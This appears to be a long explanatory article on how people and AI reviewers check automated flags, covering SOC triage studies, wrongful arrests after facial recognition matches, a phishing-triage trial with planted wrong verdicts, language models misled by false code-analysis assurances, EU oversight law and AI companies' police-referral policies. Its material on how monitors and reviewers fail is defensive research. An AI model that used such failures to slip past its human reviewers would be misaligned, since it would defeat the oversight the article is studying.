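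The adviser was also described in one of two ways, either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Its advice was wrong in about half of the rounds under both descriptions. People changed their answers 23% of the time overall, and describing the AI as well tested raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI.

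Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people knew about AI, and combined knowledge, familiarity and practical experience into one score. By their estimates, people with the lowest score changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the highest score. They interpreted this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

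The curve shows how often people were influenced to change their answers, including from wrong to right, so it does not show how often they overrelied. Horowitz and Kahn give some evidence that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to follow advice. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those who knew least about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most.

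In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

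Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That comparison looks unreliable because the calculation appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. It covers 1,592 rounds for the 702 members of the public, close to the total of about 1,560 easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it.

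The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets learn about military technology and AI, which may have made them more careful. But they were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the others. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgment, which it would be if the description were true. The description was untrue in this experiment, and a vendor's claims about its own detector may also be untrue.

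### What security analysts do and what they report

Security analysts have their own reasons to trust or distrust a detector, but researchers have rarely measured how analysts behave. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) argue that the volume of alerts makes automation necessary, and that more automation increases the risk of both automation bias and complacency. Their argument is a reasonable inference from other fields.

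In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people using an AI triage tool in a simulated SOC. The alerts arrived one after another and included clear attacks, clearly harmless activity, borderline cases and some meant to mislead. The researchers recorded each decision, how long it took, and whether it followed the tool's recommendation.

Two patterns were common. Some participants relied on the tool more as the session went on, deciding faster and overruling it less often. Others saw a misleading recommendation early, became suspicious, and kept checking and overruling the tool even after it had been right many times. Participants tended to stay in whichever pattern they settled into.

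Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation worded definitely than one with qualifications, and this was true even of some of the sceptics. A run of high-confidence recommendations made people move towards automatic acceptance sooner, while varied confidence levels slowed this shift.

These are among the few measurements from anything like real triage, but not all the participants were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras attribute the lasting suspicion to early errors, but everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an early error from differences between the people who noticed it and those who didn't. Showing the error early to one randomly chosen group and late to another would separate the two.

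Interviews cover real workplaces but depend on what people remember and choose to tell. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo, interviewed 32 security professionals, including analysts and heads of security. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an AI-generated summary edited by staff at the university's School of Management, describes his main findings. AI tools gave people fewer alerts, but each came with more explanation, confidence scores and supporting records. Singh calls the work of judging this material "explanation load". Trust in the tools rose after visible successes and fell after errors.

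Explanations can therefore increase or reduce reliance on AI. A short, fluent explanation makes a verdict easier to accept, as may have happened with the plausible but wrong reports at the internet company described earlier. A long explanation gives the analyst something to check but takes time she may not have, so she may accept the verdict without reading the explanation, or put the case aside. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

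#### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

Security managers often complain that analysts ignore alerts, while researchers worry that analysts trust machines too much. The same analyst can do both on one shift. She avoids a check whether she closes an alert unread or accepts a verdict without reviewing it, and her choice depends mainly on what she expects from the source.

Suppose Ruth receives 1,000 flags in a week. A noisy rule produces 990 of them, and ten of those are real. A careful rule produces the other ten, and six of those are real. Overall, 1.6% of the flags are real. If she assumes every flag has that chance of being real, she trusts the noisy rule slightly too much, since only 1% of its flags are real, and the careful rule far too little, since 60% of its flags are. If a triage tool then labels 50 of the noisy rule's flags "critical" without good reason, she may trust those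 50 too much while still ignoring the careful rule.

An analyst can also ignore individual alerts because she trusts the system as a whole. If Ruth believes that a triage tool will push anything serious to the top of her list, she has a reason to skip the rest. She is then relying heavily on the tool that ranks the alerts, though a manager who sees only the unopened ones might conclude that she distrusts the detectors.

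### Time pressure, the cost of checking and blame

Ruth's employer in effect makes many of her choices. If a check takes ten minutes, she can do at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 200 alerts arrive during the shift, she has to settle at least 152 of them without that check, however careful she is.

Even when the analyst has time, checking may seem to achieve little. Suppose a triage tool marks alerts as harmless and is wrong about one in 200. At ten minutes per alert, she would spend about 33 hours checking for every mistake she found. That may be worthwhile to her employer if the mistake is a serious break-in. But on most shifts she would find nothing, and a manager who counts closed alerts would see only that she was slow.

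Experiments give limited evidence that time pressure increases overreliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the survey can't separate the two causes. Relying more on advice is also reasonable when people can see less, so the increase may not be overreliance.

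Fear of blame can make an analyst act on flags she knows are weak. By the rule given earlier, the worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the weaker the flag that justifies action. Suppose a missed takeover harms Ruth's employer 50 times as much as a needless suspension. She should then suspend an account when the chance of a takeover is above about 2%. But if she expects to lose her job over a miss and to hear nothing about a needless suspension, a miss may be 1,000 times as bad for her, and she will then suspend an account when the chance is above about 0.1%.

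A flag with a 1% chance of being real falls between these two limits. Ruth may judge that chance correctly and still suspend the account, against her employer's interest and the clerk's. An observer could not tell this from automation bias, but teaching her how often the detector is wrong would not change her decision. To change it, her employer would have to change what happens to her after each kind of mistake.

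How often this happens is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from Singh's interviews, in which professionals considered whether a decision could withstand questions from regulators, lawyers or auditors, as well as whether the AI was right. They had a reason to fear blame, but the interviews do not show that this fear led them to act on more false flags.

Kahn and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. On that basis, suspending the wrong clerk should bring more blame than letting an intruder continue. A flag may reverse this, because closing it is a decision recorded under the analyst's name, and without a flag there would be no such record. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a direct test in which people judge the same missed threat with and without an earlier flag.

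Procedures can also make it harder to disagree with the tool. Singh found that some organisations require second opinions, two approvals or formal documentation when staff overrule an AI recommendation. These rules create a useful record and may prevent careless overrides. But if disagreeing requires a form and a second signature while agreeing takes one click, a busy analyst has a reason to agree, whether the tool's verdict is "threat" or "harmless".

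Military accidents show how much an organisation's habits can matter. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. The automated system made the first error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped make it fatal. Wrongly rejecting an automated system's output can be even deadlier. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress, so a general instruction to distrust automation would not have helped them.

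Holding people accountable for their decisions does not reliably make them check more. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

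## Whether human review catches false flags

Organisations that use detectors usually promise that a person will check a flag before anyone acts on it. The promise depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer has evidence that the detector lacked.
2. The reviewer judges that evidence independently of the flag.
3. The reviewer has the time and skill to judge it well.
4. The reviewer can stop the action if the flag is false.

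If all four are true, review should catch most false flags. They would be true of Ruth if she opened the equipment register, found the clerk's laptop listed there and left the account alone. Arrests that begin with a facial recognition match are a harder case. Many police departments forbid arrests based on a match alone, so someone is supposed to check the match, but innocent people have still gone to jail.

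### Angela Lipps's arrest

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged identity cards to withdraw money from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through a face-search program. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. KQ2, a local news site, reported that the program came from Clearview AI, which has gathered billions of photographs from the internet.

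West Fargo's police declined to seek charges against Lipps because nothing corroborated the match, according to her later lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. But her name also reached the Fargo police. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a detective there compared the bank's surveillance video with her social media pictures and driving licence photograph, and she became a suspect. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance images through the program. West Fargo had searched only for the face on the card, which a forger could have taken from anyone.

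According to FindLaw, county prosecutors asked for an arrest warrant and a judge approved it. On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail and that nobody interviewed her. The match was one of several reasons for the delay. She also contested her extradition, and part of her detention concerned unrelated probation violations. She faced eight felony charges in North Dakota.

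Her lawyer there produced bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors learned of the records on 12 December and the case ended on 23 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so prosecutors can charge her again. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, and says she had by then lost her home, her car and her belongings.

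In March 2026, Fargo's police defended their safeguards, but a week later their chief admitted mistakes, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. The department stopped using results from West Fargo's system and told officers to submit all face matches to its Investigations Division. In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges, among other things, that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. No court has ruled on her claims.

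### Why a second look adds little

A detective, a prosecutor and a judge all approved Lipps's arrest, but the only new material the detective is known to have examined was more photographs. Bank records, a different kind of evidence, cleared her. Her complaint says the detective never checked her financial or travel records.

Comparing photographs is a weak check on a facial recognition match because the software picks candidates who look like the suspect. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like a suspect to convince a careful observer. If a detective gets a name from a tip and that person looks like the suspect, the resemblance is strong evidence. But a system run by a Florida sheriff's office holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If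 they all show different people, about 40 of them would pass as the suspect, and the software is designed to find those 40. A strong resemblance is then likely whether the match is right or wrong.

A correct match can still lead police to arrest the wrong person. Sheriff's officers in Jacksonville, Florida, used face recognition software to search for the man in two pictures from a dating account that someone had used to approach a supposed 13-year-old. The software correctly identified the man in the pictures, and the officers arrested him, but a sex offender had copied the pictures from his Facebook page. Comparing the faces again would only have made the officers more confident, because the faces did match.

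A reviewer also can't judge a case independently of a flag they don't know exists. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler work for the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents her.

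### Line-ups built around a match

A photo line-up may not catch the software's mistake, even though the witness saw the culprit. The witness looks at the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. The test is fair only if an innocent suspect stands out no more than the fillers do. But software picks a suspect because he looks more like the culprit than almost anyone else in the database, while the fillers may fit only a general description. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

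Suppose there is an even chance that the match is right, and that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six and raises the chance to 86%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the chance to 55%. The witness's pick then adds almost no evidence, although the case file will list it as a second identification alongside the match.

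Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind. According to Lipps's complaint, no witness from the banks identified her, so her arrest was not one of them. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and under a settlement with him they may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law.

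Policies that only describe a match as a lead are easier to ignore. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when one of its detectives investigated a forged cheque in 2024. Software linked a picture from the bank's camera to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. The detective wrote in his criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail in January 2025, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

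In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling came before either side had proved its account of the facts.

### Skill, time and authority

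People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and practice alone doesn't seem to help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates picked by software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was on each list, and they made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but highly trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A department could therefore find or train skilled reviewers, though most detectives are not facial examiners.

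Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 shows how a reviewer can explain away good evidence that a match is wrong. A casino's software matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger's driving licence gave a different name, but the arresting officer suggested that someone at the licensing agency might have helped him get a false one. Later, a city attorney could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and asked a detective to investigate. The detective watched police footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

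Her review was accurate, but it came after the arrest. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, which cites the local outlet This Is Reno. A former guard at the casino testified that staff were under constant pressure to make arrests based on alerts. He said up to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10% were.

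The power to stop one's own organisation is not always enough either, because a correct review prevents harm only if it binds everyone who has received the flag. The three officials who cancelled the alert at Kenwood High School had judged it correctly. If Lipps's account is right, West Fargo's police also made the correct decision, but it protected her only from their own department.

#### Counting wrongful arrests

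Yu and Wessler name 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after a false match. In September 2026, Attack of the Fanboy reported the latest count as at least 16, attributing it to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University. Even that seems low, because the list of 14 leaves out Osorio, the man in the dating pictures, and Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina resident whom Jacksonville officers arrested over a stolen car. Adding them makes 17, although in one of those cases the match was correct.

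These counts can't show how often review fails, because a false match that a detective rejects usually leads to no arrest or news story, and nobody publishes the number of rejected matches. Measuring a reviewer's error rate requires an experiment or a large set of cases with known outcomes.

### The reviewer as a second detector

Human review works like the second test described earlier, because the reviewer examines only what the detector flagged. She can remove false alarms, but she will also dismiss some real threats unless she makes no mistakes.

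In September 2026, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi simulated this tradeoff in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, and three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst confirms 90% of the real threats and 5% of the false flags she reviews. The last two columns below convert the reported rates into counts for 10,000 events.

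| Share of flags reviewed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks acted on (of 200) | Harmless events acted on (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 194 | 1,235 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 192 | 1,068 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 177 | 69 |

Raising human review from 12% of flags to all of them prevents about 1,170 needless actions, such as blocking an employee's account, but lets 17 more attacks through. The change is worthwhile unless one missed attack does more harm than about 70 needless actions.

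Detection falls because Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the system acts automatically on every flag nobody reviews. Analysts can then only lower detection, by dismissing real threats the system would have acted on. In many SOCs, unreviewed alerts sit in a queue instead. Under that assumption, reviewing 12% of the flags would catch about 11% of attacks, and full review would still catch 88.5%. The researchers acknowledge that more review would look better if automatic responses sometimes failed.

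The paper concludes that reviewing some but not all flags is best, but its equations do not support this. The rates of misses and needless actions both change linearly with the share of flags reviewed. If every miss, needless action and review has a fixed cost, the total cost is therefore lowest when the analyst reviews either every flag or none. Reviewing only some flags could be best if the analyst became less accurate as her workload grew, which is plausible, but the model keeps her accuracy constant. It also assumes that she reviews flags at random instead of starting with the most serious.

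### A trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied real reviewers. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the AI agent he tested. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and labels each one malicious or harmless, with a short explanation.

Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 real emails to judge. He paid them according to speed and accuracy, with four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. He assigned them at random to three groups:

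- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and explanations.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, without verdicts or any mention of an AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the study's 93 emails, so Bono created some. Each set of 25 included one harmless email that the agent appeared to label malicious and one malicious email that it appeared to label harmless, both with plausible explanations. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

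| Verdict shown to the Aware group | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The second row bears most directly on false flags. Analysts who saw a false flag confirmed it more often than not. Bono argues that they were not simply accepting the agent's verdicts, because the Control group made nearly as many mistakes on the same kind of email. That is a fair reading, but it means human review was unreliable on these emails with or without the agent. The comparison is also imprecise because each analyst saw only one false flag. The trial could easily have missed an increase of 15 or 20 percentage points in the error rate.

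False reassurance had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the Control group. Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails, because the Aware group saw this one among a long run of harmless messages. Comparing the Aware and Blind groups would separate the effects of verdict and order, but Bono does not report the Blind group's figures for these emails.

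#### Leaving the "harmless" emails unreviewed

The study's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain comes from skipping the emails that the agent labels harmless, which is how Microsoft's product works. Analysts in the trial reviewed the whole queue, so Bono calculated the result by combining their answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest, assuming that the agent was always right. If it instead catches 80% of malicious emails and 80% of its flags are correct, the gain is about fivefold, or threefold if malicious emails are also more common. In the trial itself, the Aware group was only 11% faster than the Control group, a difference that chance could explain.

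By this calculation, analysts using the less accurate agent would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% in the Control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection. This conclusion is too strong, because a study of this size can't rule out a real loss.

He also argues that reviewing the "harmless" emails has little benefit because analysts mostly agree with the agent. By his own figures, the benefit seems larger. Of 100 malicious emails, the less accurate agent would flag 80 and miss 20. Analysts in the Aware group caught 54% of those it had wrongly called harmless, so reviewing the 20 would catch about 11 more. At the 12% base rate in Microsoft's sample, it would also mean reading more than 700 harmless emails and raising about 100 false alarms. A company could reasonably decide that this is too much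 work, but it would then miss about 11 threats in every 100 that analysts could have caught. Reviewing a random sample of the "harmless" emails would at least let it estimate how many threats the agent was missing.

#### The Cloud Security Alliance study

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of 148 analysts by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports more favourable results. Analysts who used an AI tool finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those who worked without it. Dropzone AI, the company that sells the tool, worked with the association on the study.

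Both studies involved a company with a product to sell, but Bono planted mistakes and reported how analysts responded to them. The headline figures in *Beyond the Hype* are averages, which can rise even if analysts accept nearly every wrong verdict, as long as the tool is usually right. The students who used the automated aid in Skitka's study also did better overall but worse on the events it got wrong.

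### A second AI as the reviewer

A language model doesn't get tired, so a company might use one to review every flag. The model would still have to avoid simply accepting what the first detector reported.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this on software code. Language models looked for security holes in C and C++ functions, with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely reported that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

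A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, it correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because an alarm made it look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances again swayed their verdicts more than false alarms did. For four of the seven, false assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions found by 13 to 19 percentage points.

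Bono's analysts showed a similar imbalance, although his groups also saw the emails in different orders. These results are fairly encouraging for false flags and worrying for missed threats. But the models had everything they needed in the code they were given, whereas a model reviewing a suspicious login has to search for the evidence that would clear it.

Tsegai and colleagues found that models often mishandle that search. Their five triage systems often closed attack alerts after a search found nothing, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating it. Asking a system to check its own work made its decisions worse. One system changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 wrong ones and reversing 79 right ones. Another corrected 25 and reversed 132. The first system made most of its changes without retrieving new records, so it was mainly reinterpreting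 the ones it already had.

Separate reviews did better. In one design by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent challenges a proposed decision and another acts as judge. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and did not overturn any correct ones. The five simpler systems also made different mistakes from one another, although they used the same underlying model. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five did so would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), compared with 60% for the best single system. It would also have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

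A second AI can be a useful reviewer if it works separately and gathers its own evidence. Telling it to be sceptical is less reliable. In Liu and Gao's study, asking a model to treat assurances as claims to verify helped at first but failed on new code. Checking each claim in a separate request raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

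### Remedies for overreliance

#### Deciding before seeing the flag

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

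Deciding before seeing the AI's answer would suit face matches, where decisions are few and serious. A detective could write down the suspect's height, build and tattoos before seeing the candidate. Trevis Williams, whom New York police wrongly arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. It would be much harder to make an analyst investigate hundreds of alerts a day before seeing each verdict. Deciding first is also only a partial safeguard. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey gave an answer before receiving advice, and they still changed it 23% of the time.

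#### Explanations that are cheap to check

An explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

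A link to the register entry for the clerk's laptop would give Ruth an explanation she could check easily. A paragraph on why the login looks suspicious would give her more to read and nothing to check it against. The false explanations in Bono's trial were also hard to check, because he made sure that none of their details obviously conflicted with the email. A person's intentions can't be seen the way the solution to a maze can, so this remedy probably works best for facts that someone can look up.

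#### Better confidence displays

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the alerts with a score of 70% are real. Face-match scores measure how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. The former casino guard in Reno described false matches with similarity scores of 100%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a calibrated score with a recommendation based on the cost of each error. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the recommendation is to escalate any alert scored above 9%, following the cost rule given earlier. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that this greatly reduces the total cost of errors, but no analysts took part in the study. It compared the 9% threshold with simulated analysts who escalated only alerts scored above 70%,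 using a data set in which more than half of the records are attacks. Lowering the threshold would reduce costs in that data set whatever analysts were shown. Calibration is worth having, but it is still unknown whether it changes what analysts do.

#### Two-person confirmation

Requiring two people to confirm a flag can help if they judge separately. If analysts like those in Bono's Aware group made independent errors, the share of false flags confirmed would fall from 54% with one analyst to 29% with two, but the share of real threats confirmed would also fall, from 88% to 77%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both analysts would see the same misleading email and the same verdict. Skitka's experiment with two-person crews found no significant reduction in either kind of error.

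A second reviewer is more useful if she examines different evidence from the first. If one person compares faces and another checks where the suspect was at the time, they are less likely to make the same mistake. In the Lipps case, a second detective comparing the same photographs might well have agreed with the first, but requesting Lipps's bank records could have ended the case before the arrest.

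### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

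Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can be exempt from this rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police from relying solely on a face search of recorded footage to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

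These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Most SOC tools will probably fall outside them, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories.

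Article 14 covers the third and fourth premises of the argument for review better than the first two. It requires competent reviewers with the power to say no, and it requires two people to check face matches separately. But it does not specify what evidence they must consult. Two officers could arguably satisfy it by each comparing the same pair of photographs, without either finding out where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

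## When AI companies report their users to the police

Someone who reviews flagged conversations at an AI company has less outside evidence to check than a SOC analyst, who can look up a laptop in an equipment register, or a detective, who can request bank records. The reviewer can read the rest of the user's chats, but usually can't find out whether the user owns a gun or is writing a thriller. The police often can, but the reviewer has to decide whether to involve them before anyone has the evidence to settle the question.

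### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems scan conversations and accounts. They include classifiers, language models that reason about the text, blocklists, and software that recognises copies of known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.
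3. If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It also tries to close the user's other accounts and to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators assess the few cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, using what OpenAI calls structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most bans for violence go no further than the third step. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether a user broke the company's rules, but the text may be a poor guide to whether the user will attack someone. OpenAI does not require a user to have named a target, a weapon or a date before it makes a referral, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

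### What six companies' policies disclose

US law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. They must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. For other dangers, the Stored Communications Act lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but does not require them to.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 27 public documents from six US companies with eight criteria for a justified referral. Several of the criteria, such as a requirement that the harm be serious, came from the rules that let therapists and email providers break confidentiality. Others were the paper's own proposals, including a requirement that a person review every case before the company contacts the police. The table summarises its findings on two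 points.

| Company | Stated grounds for disclosure | Do the documents say that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Meta | Several situations, including emergencies, fraud, and threats to rights or property | No |
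| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property and personal safety | No |

Google's and xAI's provisions do not name the police as a recipient. None of the six companies discloses which facts it uses to decide whether to report a user, requires an identifiable target before doing so, or promises to tell the user afterwards.

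OpenAI's good result depends on treating its safety statement, rather than its later privacy policy, as binding. The safety statement is narrow, but the privacy policy allows OpenAI to share information with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the safety statement, which deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy takes precedence, no company has limited its referrals to threats to life or safety. The three people who scored the documents also co-wrote the study, though they worked independently and all agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments.

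Published policies may also differ from practice. Anthropic's documents do not promise human review before a referral, but in the one Anthropic case the study describes, staff reviewed the messages first.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, Canada. She had used it to discuss scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it.

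The company also considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The Wall Street Journal later revealed that some worried employees had urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI decided that the account showed no credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral, and told nobody outside the company.

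Van Rootselaar soon began using a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on her chat history, describes months of conversations about firearms, explosives, suicide and mass shootings. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found the second account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

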